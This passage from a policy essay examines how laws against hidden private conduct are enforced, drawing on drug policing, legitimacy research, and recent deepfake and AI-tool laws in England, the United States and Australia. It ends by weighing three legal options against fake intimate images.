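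The risk also varies with how visible a person is. Suppose that 10 percent of adults in each of two neighbourhoods carry drugs. In one, people buy and use drugs indoors, and police search 50 people a year. In the other, dealers work on the street, and police search 1,000. If the searches are otherwise random, they will lead to five arrests in the first neighbourhood and 100 in the second. Police will also have searched 900 people in the second who were carrying no drugs. Anyone who relied on arrest records would think the second neighbourhood's drug problem was 20 times worse, and might send more patrols there.

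Something like this seems to have happened to Black Americans. MacCoun and Martin report that Black Americans used illegal drugs at rates similar to white Americans, or sometimes lower, but made up about half of the people in prison for drug offences. They were about an eighth of the population, so they were imprisoned for drug offences at roughly seven times the rate of everyone else. MacCoun and Martin attribute the broader inequality in enforcement partly to open-air drug markets, which poor neighbourhoods find hard to keep out.

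Imprisonment is an imperfect measure of how police enforce possession laws, because nearly all drug prisoners were suspected of some involvement in dealing. Sentencing rules also widened the racial gap in imprisonment. Selling 5 grams of crack cocaine, which was more common in Black communities, carried the same five-year minimum sentence as selling 500 grams of powder. But people who avoid prison can still be jailed before trial. In three Maryland counties, this happened to a third of people arrested for marijuana possession, although courts sentenced almost none of them to jail.

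There is less evidence that this kind of policing damages trust. The National Research Council reports critics' argument that intrusive, severe drug laws alienate people and so weaken the informal pressure of family and neighbours. It also cites work suggesting that conditions in some neighbourhoods can "delegitimize law", but says the relationship between law and informal pressure is poorly understood. A survey showing distrust of the police would not by itself show that drug laws had caused it, because people who distrust the police may live where police were already behaving badly for other reasons.

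### Does the threat of punishment deter users?

In *Drugs and the Law*, a review by the psychologist Robert MacCoun (1993), he identified at least seven mechanisms by which the law affects drug use. Prohibition can raise prices, make drugs harder to find and make people fear punishment, but some of its effects are unintended and counterproductive. For example, a ban might make a drug more attractive because it is forbidden, though the National Research Council says there is little direct evidence of this.

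According to the council, the research MacCoun reviewed generally found that beliefs about legal risk explain very little of why some people use drugs and others don't. Another study found no relationship between the length of prison terms in a state's law and how many high-school seniors used marijuana or cocaine. One would expect this when the chance of detection is so low. The council thinks current enforcement may influence where people carry and use drugs more than whether they do.

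About a dozen American states reduced their penalties for marijuana possession in the 1970s. Most comparisons with other states found no significant difference in use, though one found that the change raised the number of people using marijuana in a given year by 6 to 7 percent. These comparisons are less informative than they look, because people can't respond to a change they don't know about. MacCoun, Pacula and colleagues found that similar shares of adults believed they could go to jail for possession, whether or not their state had removed that penalty. In addition, five of the 12 states with a reputation for having decriminalised marijuana still treated possession as a crime in 2001.

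The Netherlands changed how it treated the sale of cannabis as well as its possession. MacCoun and Reuter, whose work the 2008 paper summarises, found no measurable effect on use in the first decade after the Dutch stopped punishing possession. Use rose later, which they tentatively attribute to the rapid spread of coffee shops that sold cannabis openly. If they are right, making cannabis easy to buy increased use more than ending punishment for possession did.

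### Portugal and Oregon

In 2001 Portugal stopped treating possession of small amounts of any drug for personal use as a crime. Possession is still illegal, but users go before a local panel that can fine them or refer them to treatment. Donohue, Ewing and Peloquin call this kind of system depenalisation. Portugal expanded treatment around the same time, so its later record cannot show what the change in the law did by itself.

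Oregon voters made a similar change in November 2020 by passing Measure 110, which also moved millions of dollars into treatment and other services. It took effect in February 2021, and the rate of fatal overdoses that year was about 50 percent higher than in the year before. In March 2024 the state legislature made possession a crime again, starting that September.

Researchers disagree about whether the measure caused any of the deaths. Spencer estimated that it led to 182 extra deaths in 2021, while Joshi and colleagues detected no change attributable to it. Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* that neither study fully accounted for fentanyl. The drug had been spreading across the country from east to west for years, and its share of Oregon's drug seizures jumped in the first half of 2021, just as the law changed.

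Zoorob and colleagues used trends in other states to estimate how many people would have died in Oregon without Measure 110. Before accounting for fentanyl, they found about 1.8 extra deaths per 100,000 people every six months, or roughly 310 over two years. The increase disappeared when they adjusted for fentanyl's share of the drugs that police sent to laboratories. Their adjusted estimate ranges from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more, so they cannot rule out a modest effect in either direction.

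Zoorob and colleagues' adjustment for fentanyl would hide some of the law's effect if decriminalisation itself had helped fentanyl to spread. Any hidden effect seems unlikely to be large, because fentanyl's share had already jumped in neighbouring Washington in late 2020, before either state decriminalised possession. A change in the law can also alter which drugs police seize and send for testing, which would make the measure of fentanyl's spread less reliable. On balance, Zoorob and colleagues have the better explanation for most of the increase.

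Oregon reversed its policy for other reasons besides deaths. Police said the measure made it harder to deal with public drug use, and treatment services did not grow enough to meet the need. *(Re)criminalization of drug use* calls the experiment unsuccessful and attributes this to an abrupt change of policy during a housing crisis, the pandemic and the spread of fentanyl. It also describes television footage of people using drugs in a huge encampment in Portland. A state can ban drug use in public without banning possession at home, and police can enforce the public ban without searching anyone.

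### What carries over to AI

The record of precursor controls supports putting duties on the few suppliers of advanced chips. A developer who loses access to advanced chips can't switch products as easily as a drug maker can switch chemicals. Methamphetamine producers found new supplies within months, while building a rival chip industry takes years. The limits on cold medicines mostly stopped small producers, which is a further argument against checking the identity of everyone who rents a single chip.

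Model weights are very different from drugs because people need to download a model only once. Drugs get used up, so users have to keep going back to a seller, and each purchase gives police another chance to notice. If a model hosting site closed for four months, only newcomers and people who wanted a newer model would have to look elsewhere.

Dependence makes some drug users unusually determined to find another supplier, though MacCoun and Martin note that even addicts buy less when prices rise. Most people curious about a tool for making fake nude pictures probably have a weaker motive, so a small obstacle might put off more of them. But drug policy can also offer treatment to heavy users, and there is no obvious equivalent for someone who misuses an AI model without being dependent on it. MacCoun and Martin cite an estimate that cutting American cocaine consumption by 1 percent would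 cost $34 million through treatment and $246 million through domestic enforcement, although they warn that the method may exaggerate how well treatment works.

A model on a laptop is also harder to detect than drugs in a pocket, because an officer can't find it by patting someone down. Without complaints, a law against possessing certain models would mostly catch people whose devices the police were already searching for other reasons. The drug arrests suggest that those people would not be a representative sample of everyone who broke the law.

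## Do rules against hidden private acts weaken respect for the law?

After visiting the United States during Prohibition, Albert Einstein wrote that nothing does more to destroy respect for government than laws nobody can enforce. Critics of laws against private conduct still make this argument, and it would apply to a ban on keeping certain AI models at home. If they are right, such a ban could do harm well beyond the people it catches. The argument has five steps:

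1. Many people break the rule.
2. The state punishes few of them, or picks them more or less at random.
3. The public notices.
4. People think less of the law in general.
5. They become readier to break other laws.

On this account, the law loses legitimacy, which is people's belief that an authority has a right to their obedience, apart from any fear of punishment.

Drug and file-sharing laws show that a law can be widely broken and rarely enforced. But if few people want to do what a law forbids, few will break it, even if they could hide it, and the argument that widespread violations weaken respect for the law does not apply.

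The public may also not notice when these rules are broken. An act that leaves no trace for the police usually leaves none for the neighbours, so people have to learn about it from friends or the press. They often know little about the law itself. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013), in *Putting Desert in Its Place*, asked 530 people about the maximum sentences for 17 crimes where they lived, and very few had accurate information.

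### Fuller's requirement

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the argument some theoretical support in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Fuller imagined a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways, for example by keeping the rules secret or changing them constantly. In the last, Rex's officials do not act according to the rules he has announced. Fuller thought citizens were obliged to follow the published rules and the government was obliged, in return, to judge them only by those rules. If officials stop doing so, citizens have less reason to follow the rules.

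This requirement concerns how officials behave, so a low detection rate doesn't necessarily violate it. Police who investigate every burglary but solve only one in ten are still applying the law, but they aren't if they know of a hundred offenders and charge only the two they dislike. Hidden acts can lead to this kind of selective enforcement, because police have no complaints to follow up and must choose suspects on some other basis.

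Fuller applied similar reasoning to laws against homosexual acts between consenting adults. He opposed these laws because nobody could enforce them, so they invited blackmail and left a wide gap between the written law and practice. He thought people could agree on this without agreeing about the morality of the acts. This is a good argument about what a government owes its citizens, but it doesn't establish whether citizens lose respect for the law when the gap is wide.

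### Does disrespect spread from one law to another?

The psychologist Tom Tyler did the best-known research on why people obey the law. In the spring of 1984, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 people in Chicago, and a year later they reinterviewed 804 of them. They asked about everyday offences such as littering, noise and illegal parking, and about how obliged people felt to obey the law in general. Tyler's summary, *Obeying the Law in America*, reports that compliance depended both on whether people saw the authorities as legitimate and on whether they thought the law was morally right. Tyler (2015) concluded that legitimacy shapes compliance at least as much as worry about punishment does.

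Tyler's work partly counts against the fear that one bad law will weaken others, though people who have that fear often cite it. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein point out that his finding about morality mainly concerned the particular law in question. Tyler also found that people generally felt a strong obligation to obey even laws they disagreed with. Someone who ignored a ban on an image generator because they thought it was silly could still pay their taxes.

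Until 2005, it seems no one had directly tested whether disrespect for one law spreads to others. In *Flouting the Law*, Nadler gave 98 students six newspaper stories, three of them about laws. Half the students read versions that made the laws seem fair, and the other half read versions that made them seem unfair, for example by stressing the threat to privacy if landlords could search tenants' flats without a warrant. A different experimenter then presented what looked like an unrelated study and asked the students how likely they were to commit eight offences, from speeding to taking office supplies home.

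Students who had read about unfair laws said they were more likely to offend than the other group did, by a modest 0.41 standard deviations. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one who had read about unfair laws would report the greater willingness about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the stories had no effect. Copying software was the only individual offence for which the difference was statistically significant. The students were also predicting their behaviour minutes after reading the stories, so the result doesn't show that they would actually break the law a month later.

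Nadler's next experiment measured something closer to behaviour, the verdicts of mock jurors. First, 228 students watched a television report about a young man who walked away while his friend attacked a child, whom the friend then killed. Some read that the young man went to prison for a year, and others that he went unpunished. All then acted as jurors in the case of a homeless man who had plainly stolen a shopping cart and would get life in prison if convicted. Acquitting him meant defying the judge's instructions. Overall, the students who had read that the young man went unpunished were no more likely to acquit, contrary to Nadler's prediction. When Nadler separated the results by sex, the women's verdicts leaned in the predicted direction and the men's leaned the other way. According to Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, a later version with members of the public did find the predicted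 effect.

In *Moral spillovers* (Mullen and Nadler, 2008), students read about the trial of a doctor accused of performing an illegal late abortion. To measure small acts of dishonesty, the researchers lent the students pens secretly numbered in invisible ink and counted who took them. When the doctor was convicted, 25 percent of students with strong pro-choice convictions took the pen, compared with 4 percent of students without strong moral convictions about abortion. When the doctor was acquitted, none of the strongly pro-choice students took it, compared with 15 percent of the other group. Whether the trial had been fair made no significant difference.

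The experiment is clever but tiny. The published statistics for the conviction imply that three out of 12 students took a pen in one group and one out of 28 in the other. If one of those three had returned the pen, the difference would not have been significant. In a second study, people wrote about someone else's immoral act, a frustrating experience or an ordinary Tuesday. They then tossed a coin in private and reported the result, knowing that tails would earn them money. Seventy-six percent of those who wrote about immorality reported tails, compared with 60.5 percent of those who wrote about Tuesday. With about 25 people in the first group and 43 in the second, chance could easily produce that gap.

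### Unjust sentences and their effects

Paul Robinson, Geoffrey Goodwin and Michael Reisig tested whether unjust punishments damage what they call the law's moral credibility. They showed people seven real cases, most with outrageous sentences. A man got eight years for importing seafood in plastic containers instead of cardboard ones, while a diplomat's son who had committed several rapes got no prison time. People then answered questions such as whether they would hand in a gun they had found or go back to pay a restaurant bill they had forgotten. In the second of two studies, those who had read about fairer sentences averaged 6.22 on a nine-point scale of respect and cooperation, compared with a little over 5, roughly the midpoint, for those who had read the outrageous cases.

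Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein call these studies the most robust support to date for the idea, but object that the cases were extreme and that participants saw seven of them at once. Their own experiments found much less support. They measured dissatisfaction among the 530 people mentioned earlier by how far each person thought current sentences were from the right ones, then compared it with that person's willingness to offend on Nadler's questionnaire. The correlations were 0.1 in one group and 0.22 in the other, so dissatisfaction accounted for between 1 and 5 percent of the variation in willingness to offend.

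They then ran two experiments in which some people read about fair sentences and others about unfair ones, such as 20 years for stealing a T-shirt. Neither experiment found a significant difference in willingness to offend or to cooperate. In the second, people who read about unfair sentences said they were slightly less likely to offend. With roughly 80 to 100 people in each group, the experiments would probably have detected an effect as large as Nadler's but could have missed a smaller one.

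Robinson and Holcomb have since replied to critics in *The Criminogenic Effects of Damaging Criminal Law's Moral Credibility* (2021), arguing that many real-world events also support the theory. In *Empirical Desert and Preventive Justice*, Slobogin (2014) says the remaining disagreement is about how much good it does to match punishment to public opinion. A small effect seems more likely for a law that people hardly ever see enforced, since all the positive results came from people who had just read about an injustice.

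### Does legitimacy lead people to obey?

Even if a bad law reduces respect for the law, that weakens obedience to other laws only if respect makes people obey. Most of the evidence on this link comes from research on policing, where Tyler and others argue that fair treatment by the police makes the law seem more legitimate, and that this makes people more law-abiding.

Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged this in 2017, saying that research had not credibly established the causal links. Trinkner and colleagues (2019) explain one of their objections in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*: the influence could run the other way. Someone who often breaks the law may come to see the police as unfair, partly to justify their own behaviour. A survey would then find that law-abiding people respect the police more, even if respect had no effect on their conduct. Interviewing the same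 people twice, as Tyler did, helps show which came first, but a third factor, such as upbringing, could still explain both.

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the newer research and reached a similar conclusion about crime. They value fair treatment for its own sake but expect it to affect obedience only modestly. Research has progressed slowly, partly because experiments on real lawbreaking are hard to run. *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly use written scenarios about police encounters, which mostly measure attitudes.

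### How a strict law can silence witnesses

An unpopular law could also increase lawbreaking without anyone losing respect for the law. Acemoglu and Jackson (2018), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, built a mathematical model in which people work in pairs and do better when their partner behaves as they do. The authorities can check only a few people, so they rely on partners to report offences. Law-abiding people have a reason to report a lawbreaking partner, because the law will then force the partner to behave more like them. Lawbreakers don't want to report one another because, as the economists explain in VoxEU, they already suit each other as partners and reporting could bring an investigation of their own affairs.

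Suppose builders work in pairs and must declare the cash they earn. Hiding some of it gains a builder $1,000, and the fine is $4,000, so cheating pays if the chance of getting caught is below 25 percent. The tax office catches 5 percent of cheats on its own. Half of honest builders would report a cheating partner, but cheats never report anyone.

If 80 percent of builders are honest, a cheat has about a 43 percent chance of getting caught, so the expected fine is about $1,720 and cheating doesn't pay. The government then extends the law to every small favour between neighbours, which almost nobody considers taxable income, and only 20 percent of builders fully comply. A builder who took $50 for fixing a neighbour's fence now has a reason to keep inspectors away, and so won't report a partner who hides much more. The chance of getting caught falls to 14.5 percent and the expected fine to $580.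 Even builders who used to declare everything would now gain by cheating. In this example, cheating pays once fewer than about 42 percent of builders are honest.

The working-paper version of *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* uses a model to show that a tighter law improves the behaviour of those who still obey it but leads more people to break it. Larger fines reduce the number of lawbreakers, but the remaining lawbreakers exceed the legal limit by more because they adapt to one another. Tightening a law gradually can work better than a sudden change. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured how large the effects would be for an AI law.

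A student who makes a fake picture alone at home has no partner who might report it, so reluctance to report makes no difference at that point. It could matter once the picture reaches other people. If the law also banned keeping a popular image model, many classmates would have something to hide and might hesitate to tell a teacher or the police. Enforcement against posted pictures depends heavily on complaints, so a ban on private possession could weaken it.

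People may also copy lawbreaking that they hear about. Goerg, Himmler and König's *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (2024) reports from laboratory and field experiments that seeing others break one norm can lead people to break another, especially a similar one. In one experiment, workers who learned about tax evasion by celebrities stole more. This supports the worry about widely broken laws, but only where people hear about the breaches. Mullen and Nadler suggest that the same process might explain their own results.

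### Hidden acts that the law forbids with wide support

Several laws against hidden acts have not weakened respect for the law. In 1991 England's highest court ended husbands' general immunity from conviction for raping their wives, and by 1993 every American state had made marital rape a crime in at least some circumstances. These offences usually happen at home without witnesses, and many are never reported to the police. Yet people seldom conclude that the law should permit them, and usually complain instead that the police and courts do too little.

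Sweden's ban on hitting children is even harder for the critics to explain, because it took effect in 1979 without any penalty of its own. The government sent information to families and had it printed on milk cartons. About half of Swedes had approved of physical punishment in the mid-1960s. Support had already fallen to roughly a quarter around the time of the ban, and was 11 percent by 1994. The ban can't explain the earlier decline, and some of the later decline would probably have happened anyway. But Swedes clearly did not reject the ban, even though the police could hardly enforce it inside the home.

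Reports to the police of assaults on young Swedish children rose after the ban. The psychologist Joan Durrant attributes the rise to people becoming more willing to report violence, while critics of the ban have suggested that violence itself increased. Police figures alone can't show whether violence increased, because they count only reported cases.

Stricter enforcement can also discourage reporting. In 2009 the economist Radha Iyengar found that killings by partners had increased in American states that required police to make an arrest after domestic violence. She suggested that some victims had stopped calling the police because they didn't want their partner arrested. Later researchers re-examined these laws without finding the increase, so the effect is in doubt. The concern is still reasonable when a victim lives with the offender or depends on them for money.

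Laws against possessing child abuse images reach furthest into private life, because keeping a file on a home computer can be an offence. They still have wide support. The images record the abuse of real children, and most people have no wish to see them. Police can start an investigation from an online service's report or a payment record, so they do not have to search homes at random. There is little research on whether these laws changed people's attitudes, which were probably already hostile to the images.

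### Can a law change what people think is right?

Sweden's experience suggests that a law may influence opinion even when it is rarely enforced. Legal scholars call this the expressive effect of law. Nadler gives the example of smoking bans, from which smokers learned that other people objected to their smoke. Smokers in restaurants then obeyed with little policing because they expected someone nearby to complain. A person alone with a laptop has no reason to expect that.

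Some of the effect may still work in private. Kara-Yakoubian's *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* describes four experiments in which people judged the same act more harshly when it was illegal. Earlier research on court rulings gave mixed results, perhaps because real rulings come with political arguments and news coverage. People who judge others more harshly for breaking a law also may not change their own behaviour.

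Nadler (2017) argues that people's response to a law depends on the groups they belong to. Parents in a group that already disapproves of smacking may take a ban as support, whereas young file sharers in Sweden still thought file sharing was acceptable after the law became stricter. A tough law can also suggest that violations are common, as when a loud campaign against tax cheats gives the impression that everybody cheats. Bénabou and Tirole (2025) use a theoretical model in *Laws and Norms* to show that softening a law can be better if this signals that people are willing to contribute to the public good.

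### Which cause has the best evidence?

Critics of unenforceable laws often combine four complaints: offenders rarely get caught, people disagree with the rule, enforcement is intrusive, and the police enforce the rule selectively. Prohibition and the war on drugs had all four problems, so it is hard to tell from them which one weakened respect for the law.

Of the possible reasons such rules might weaken respect for the law, low detection has the weakest evidence. The experiments on spillover varied how just the law or the outcome seemed, but a good test would keep the rule and penalty the same and vary only the chance of getting caught. People accept laws against violence at home even though it is hard to detect, which suggests that low detection by itself does little harm to respect, at least when people agree with the rule. It still weakens deterrence.

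The evidence on selective enforcement is suggestive. Nadler describes a 1988 telephone survey of American taxpayers, in which those who knew someone who had ended up paying the tax office more than they supposedly owed thought the tax laws less fair and were more willing to cheat. But people who already meant to cheat may have been quicker to believe such stories, and overcharging a taxpayer isn't quite the same as singling that person out. A British commission on drug laws said that concentrating on cannabis "weakens respect for the law", but this was a judgement it did not test. The unequal policing of drug possession gives people a good reason to resent the police, whether or not it makes them break other laws.

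There is better evidence that intrusive enforcement makes people lose trust. *The limits of procedural justice* is sceptical about much of this research but accepts that three decades of work have convincingly linked perceptions of fair procedure with legitimacy. Nagin and Telep also report encouraging evidence that community policing with elements of fair treatment improves people's views of the police. These studies mostly concern ordinary encounters with officers. A search of someone's computer exposes far more of their life than a traffic stop, so it could well damage trust more, especially if the police find nothing.

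Disagreement with the rule is the best-supported cause of lawbreaking. People who think an offence is seriously wrong are the least likely to say they have committed it, and Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein cite research in which people who disagreed with the laws on speeding and marijuana were much more likely to break them. Nearly all of this evidence is about people breaking the law they disagree with, and the evidence that disobedience spreads to other laws is much weaker.

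When an AI rule covers private conduct, what it prohibits matters at least as much as the chance of catching anyone. Most people would probably agree that a student should not make a fake nude of a classmate, even in private. But a ban on keeping a general image model would be intrusive to enforce and would cover many people who had done nothing they considered wrong.

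## How do AI laws treat private creation and possession?

Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to make a fake nude picture of another adult without their consent, even if nobody else sees it. Less than four years earlier, the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law, had advised against creating such an offence.

### Should making a picture be a crime?

The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) proposed to criminalise taking or sharing an intimate picture without consent, whatever the motive. It did not propose to criminalise making one, which means altering or generating a picture so that someone appears nude or sexual. People the Commission consulted had said that making such pictures may be common and can do similar harm. But the Commission concluded that most of the harm arises when someone shares the picture or threatens to, and it wanted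 both to be crimes.

The Commission also left out keeping an intimate picture without consent. Such an offence could catch people who had forgotten where they stored old files, and the police could not act on every report. People often know that a former partner still has their photos and can report it, so police time is as much of a difficulty as detection. The Commission thought these victims "would not get the outcome they want" even if possession were a crime.

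Allen (2022) reports in *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* that the Law Commission believed people who never learn of a fake suffer little or no harm, so punishing its maker would restrict freedom of expression too much. Allen finds this inconsistent, because the Commission also said that prosecutors should not have to prove harm, which suggests that the act itself is wrong. Under the Commission's proposals, secretly photographing someone in a changing room would be a crime even if the victim never found out. The Commission answered that taking a real picture violates privacy more tangibly.

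Allen adds that a hacker could leak a picture once it exists, and that the maker is responsible for this risk. She is unconvinced by the objection that the offence would be hard to enforce, because the offence would still give victims options and set a standard.

The Commission was probably right that sharing causes most of the harm, but that is mainly a reason to punish sharing more severely. Its report also appeared in July 2022, a month before the public release of Stable Diffusion. Home image generators have since made fakes much easier to produce. This strengthens Allen's point about leaks, but it doesn't settle whether a victim who never finds out has been harmed.

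### The offences of creating and requesting

Parliament sided with the Commission's critics in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The Act makes it an offence to intentionally create a realistic intimate image of someone who doesn't consent, unless the creator reasonably believes they do. Prosecutors don't have to prove a motive, but the accused can offer a reasonable excuse as a defence. The maximum sentence is six months in prison and a fine.

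Asking someone else to make such a picture is also a crime, even if that person is abroad or never makes it. Requests should be easier to prove than private creation because they often leave a message or payment record on someone else's computer.

Prosecutors normally have six months to charge someone with a minor offence, which could easily run out before anyone found a hidden picture. For these offences, the Act gives them up to three years, provided they act within six months of having enough evidence. The court can also take away the picture and the device holding it by treating them as things used in the crime.

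The new offences cover only pictures that appear to show an adult. If the student's classmate looks under 18 in the picture, older laws against making or possessing indecent images of children apply, which also cover realistic fakes. So a student in England who made a fake nude of a 15-year-old classmate would already have been breaking the law before 2026.

Keeping a fake of an adult that someone else made is still not an offence under the Act. South Korea goes further, with maximum sentences of seven years for creating a sexual deepfake and three for possessing, buying, saving or watching one, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for Northern Ireland's legislators.

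The English offences went unused for months after Parliament passed them in summer 2025. In *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026), a written answer for the government, Levitt said ministers needed time to manage the effects of the change. According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), the controversy over sexualised pictures made with Grok then prompted the government to act, and a minister signed the necessary regulations on 15 January.

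No news outlet seems to have reported a prosecution for creation alone by early December. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that anonymous accounts, national borders and difficulty getting data from platforms can hinder investigations into images made with Grok. An image made on a home computer, with no provider's records, should be even harder to investigate unless the police already have the computer.

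### Tools made for abuse images

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies to an earlier step, getting the tool. It criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, including a program, a data file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years. People have a defence to a possession charge if they didn't know what they had and had no cause to suspect it, or if someone sent it to them unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Hosting companies are exempt if they didn't know about the tool and remove it promptly once they find out. As of late August 2026, the official text listed the offence as not yet in force.

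The words "made or adapted" limit the offence. They probably exclude an ordinary image model that someone could misuse, but cover a variant that someone has trained to produce abuse images. The case is harder when someone adapts a model for adult pornography and also removes the safeguards that stopped it from depicting children. A court might then have to decide what the adaptation was for.

The images are already illegal, so banning the tool may mainly help police get evidence. An offender can generate pictures, look at them and delete them, keeping only the model. If police find the model on a seized laptop, they won't have to recover the deleted pictures. But they still need a reason to seize the laptop. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a related power for border officers to make travellers unlock their devices. Officers must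 reasonably suspect that the traveller has abuse images, so they can't search at random.

The Act penalises making and supplying tools that create fake intimate pictures of adults, but not possessing such tools. The offence took effect on 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years. It applies if a reasonable person would consider that the supplier was providing the tool for that use. Suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use on people who hadn't consented. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the offence in October.

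It makes sense to treat possession of the two kinds of tool differently. Adults can consent to fake nude pictures of themselves, so owning a tool that makes such pictures doesn't show that the owner has wronged anyone. But almost nobody has a lawful use for a tool built to produce child abuse images, and the Act has separate defences for police and regulators who need to handle one.

### Possession at home in the United States

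American courts give more protection to what people keep at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a house for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of obscene film. Obscenity is, roughly, patently offensive sexual material without serious value, and the government can ban its sale. But the Supreme Court overturned the owner's conviction for possessing the films, holding that the government may not dictate what people read or watch at home.

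The Court limited this right in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), which allowed states to punish people for keeping sexual images of real children at home. The Court reasoned that a ban could shrink the market for the images and so protect the children abused to make them. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court held that this reasoning didn't apply to computer-generated images involving no real child, and struck down a ban that wasn't limited to obscene images. Congress responded in 2003 with a ban on obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor exists.

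The prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, tested that law. Prosecutors say he ran Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make obscene pictures of children who don't exist, and sent some to a real minor. The Independent reports that his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them showing child sexual abuse. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed the possession charge because of *Stanley*, but kept the charges of producing the images, distributing them, and sending them to a minor.

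The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026, in an opinion reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The government had argued that such images could help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal and sustain the market for real images. It also said that AI pictures had become so realistic that prosecutors would struggle to prove which images showed real children. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all these arguments in 2002 and that only the Supreme Court could overrule that decision.

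The last argument also supports regulating a proxy, because the government would ban one kind of image on the grounds that it makes another kind harder to detect. The argument has become stronger since 2002, when computer-generated pictures were usually easy to recognise. Two of the three judges wrote separately that they would welcome new guidance from the Supreme Court in a suitable case.

The ruling binds federal courts in only three states (Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin) and covers only possession. Anderegg still faced three other charges when the court ruled, including one for producing the images, so he might be convicted of making images that he had a right to keep on his laptop. The appeal court didn't address this possibility, because the government had appealed only on possession. The Eighth Circuit rejected a constitutional challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene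 drawn images, in a case reproduced in Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*. Receiving a file involves somebody outside the home, and *Stanley* doesn't protect that.

*Anderegg* is also little help to someone who makes a fake nude of a real child. In 2002 the Supreme Court did not rule on "morphed" pictures, which are innocent photographs of real children altered to look sexual, but it said they affect real children's interests. The law seems less settled if the person pictured is an adult. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publishing such a picture, not making it, and a court would have to weigh *Stanley*'s protection of the home against the interests of the person pictured, who never agreed to appear.

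### How hidden acts come to light

In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent suspected abuse images to a minor's account. It sent the report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such tips in the United States. In the same conversation, the user had explained how he made the images with Stable Diffusion. Police linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home with a warrant. British platforms now have a similar duty to report child abuse content to the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act*.

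Other evidence comes from seized devices. Tech Times UK's *Washington Man Allegedly Used AI to Turn Hundreds of Children's Public Photos* (2026) describes a federal case against a 23-year-old whose phone held hundreds of altered pictures. Prosecutors were able to charge him with possession because the photographs were allegedly of real children.

Victims find some of the pictures themselves. In Australia's first federal deepfake prosecution, a young woman saw her school graduation photo on a pornographic website, according to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026). The man responsible had spread the material through several accounts on X. IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty and avoided prison. Bailie explains that the Australian federal offence is transmitting the picture, with a maximum sentence of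 six years, or seven if the offender also created it. Prosecutors can therefore punish creation without detecting it separately.

In the American message case and the Australian one, the offender had sent or posted something before anyone investigated. These cases can't show how many people make such pictures and keep them to themselves, since those people rarely come to anyone's attention, except perhaps when a partner sees the screen or a repair shop finds the files.

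### Copyright and unapproved models

Copyright owners have a similar problem with models that run at home. Techdirt's *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (2026) argues that the EU's 2019 copyright directive assumed people would share material through a few large platforms, which could filter uploads. Suppose a fan adapts an open model at home to draw a comic-book character. No platform filters the pictures, and no AI company receives the fan's requests. The publisher can find the adapted model or the pictures if the fan posts them online, but otherwise probably won't know they exist.

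One fan who makes private pictures costs the publisher very little, but if a million fans do it, they might buy noticeably fewer books. Many European countries already deal with private copying of music and films by adding a levy to the price of blank discs and copying devices. A similar levy on powerful graphics cards would be easy to collect at the shop without any searches. But people who bought the cards for games or scientific work would also have to pay it.

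Proposals made in 2026 would ban AI models that fail an official review. MacCarthy's version, described in an earlier section, would work mainly through hosting sites and cloud companies. If lawmakers also penalised people for using an unapproved model at home, police could identify an exact copy by its digital fingerprint once they had someone's computer. That would be easier than proving what a model was adapted for, but it would show only that the person had the file. A programmer who used the model to repair old software would be as guilty as someone who used it to attack a hospital, and would probably take less care to hide the file.

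### Three laws for one fake picture

Lawmakers who want to protect the student's classmate have three main options.

| | Offence of private creation | Duty on tool suppliers | Removal after posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What starts enforcement** | A complaint, a tip or a device seized for another reason | A test of the tool, or complaints about it | A request from the victim |
| **Who escapes** | Nearly everyone who keeps the picture private | Users of open models at home and of foreign sites | Anyone who never posts, or shares only in private groups |
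| **Intrusion needed** | A search of a person's computer or phone | Checks on users' requests by the supplier | A check of the posted picture |
| **Message to victims** | Making the picture was wrong, whoever saw it | Companies should not provide the means | The picture can come down, but someone has to find it first |

A supplier duty is the only one of the three that can stop the picture from being made. If the student uses a website that blocks the request, there is no picture for the classmate to discover or the police to search for. The duty does nothing if the student already has an open model and adapts it at home, as in the first section's example. Only a creation offence applies then, and it relies on the student's fear of being caught or respect for the law.

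Removal is the most useful measure when the poster is anonymous, because the platform can take down a picture without knowing who made it. The British government's overview of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists a 48-hour removal duty, the same limit as in the American law, and court orders to delete images. A deletion order can cover copies on the offender's own devices, which a platform can't remove, but a court can make one only after the offender has been identified.

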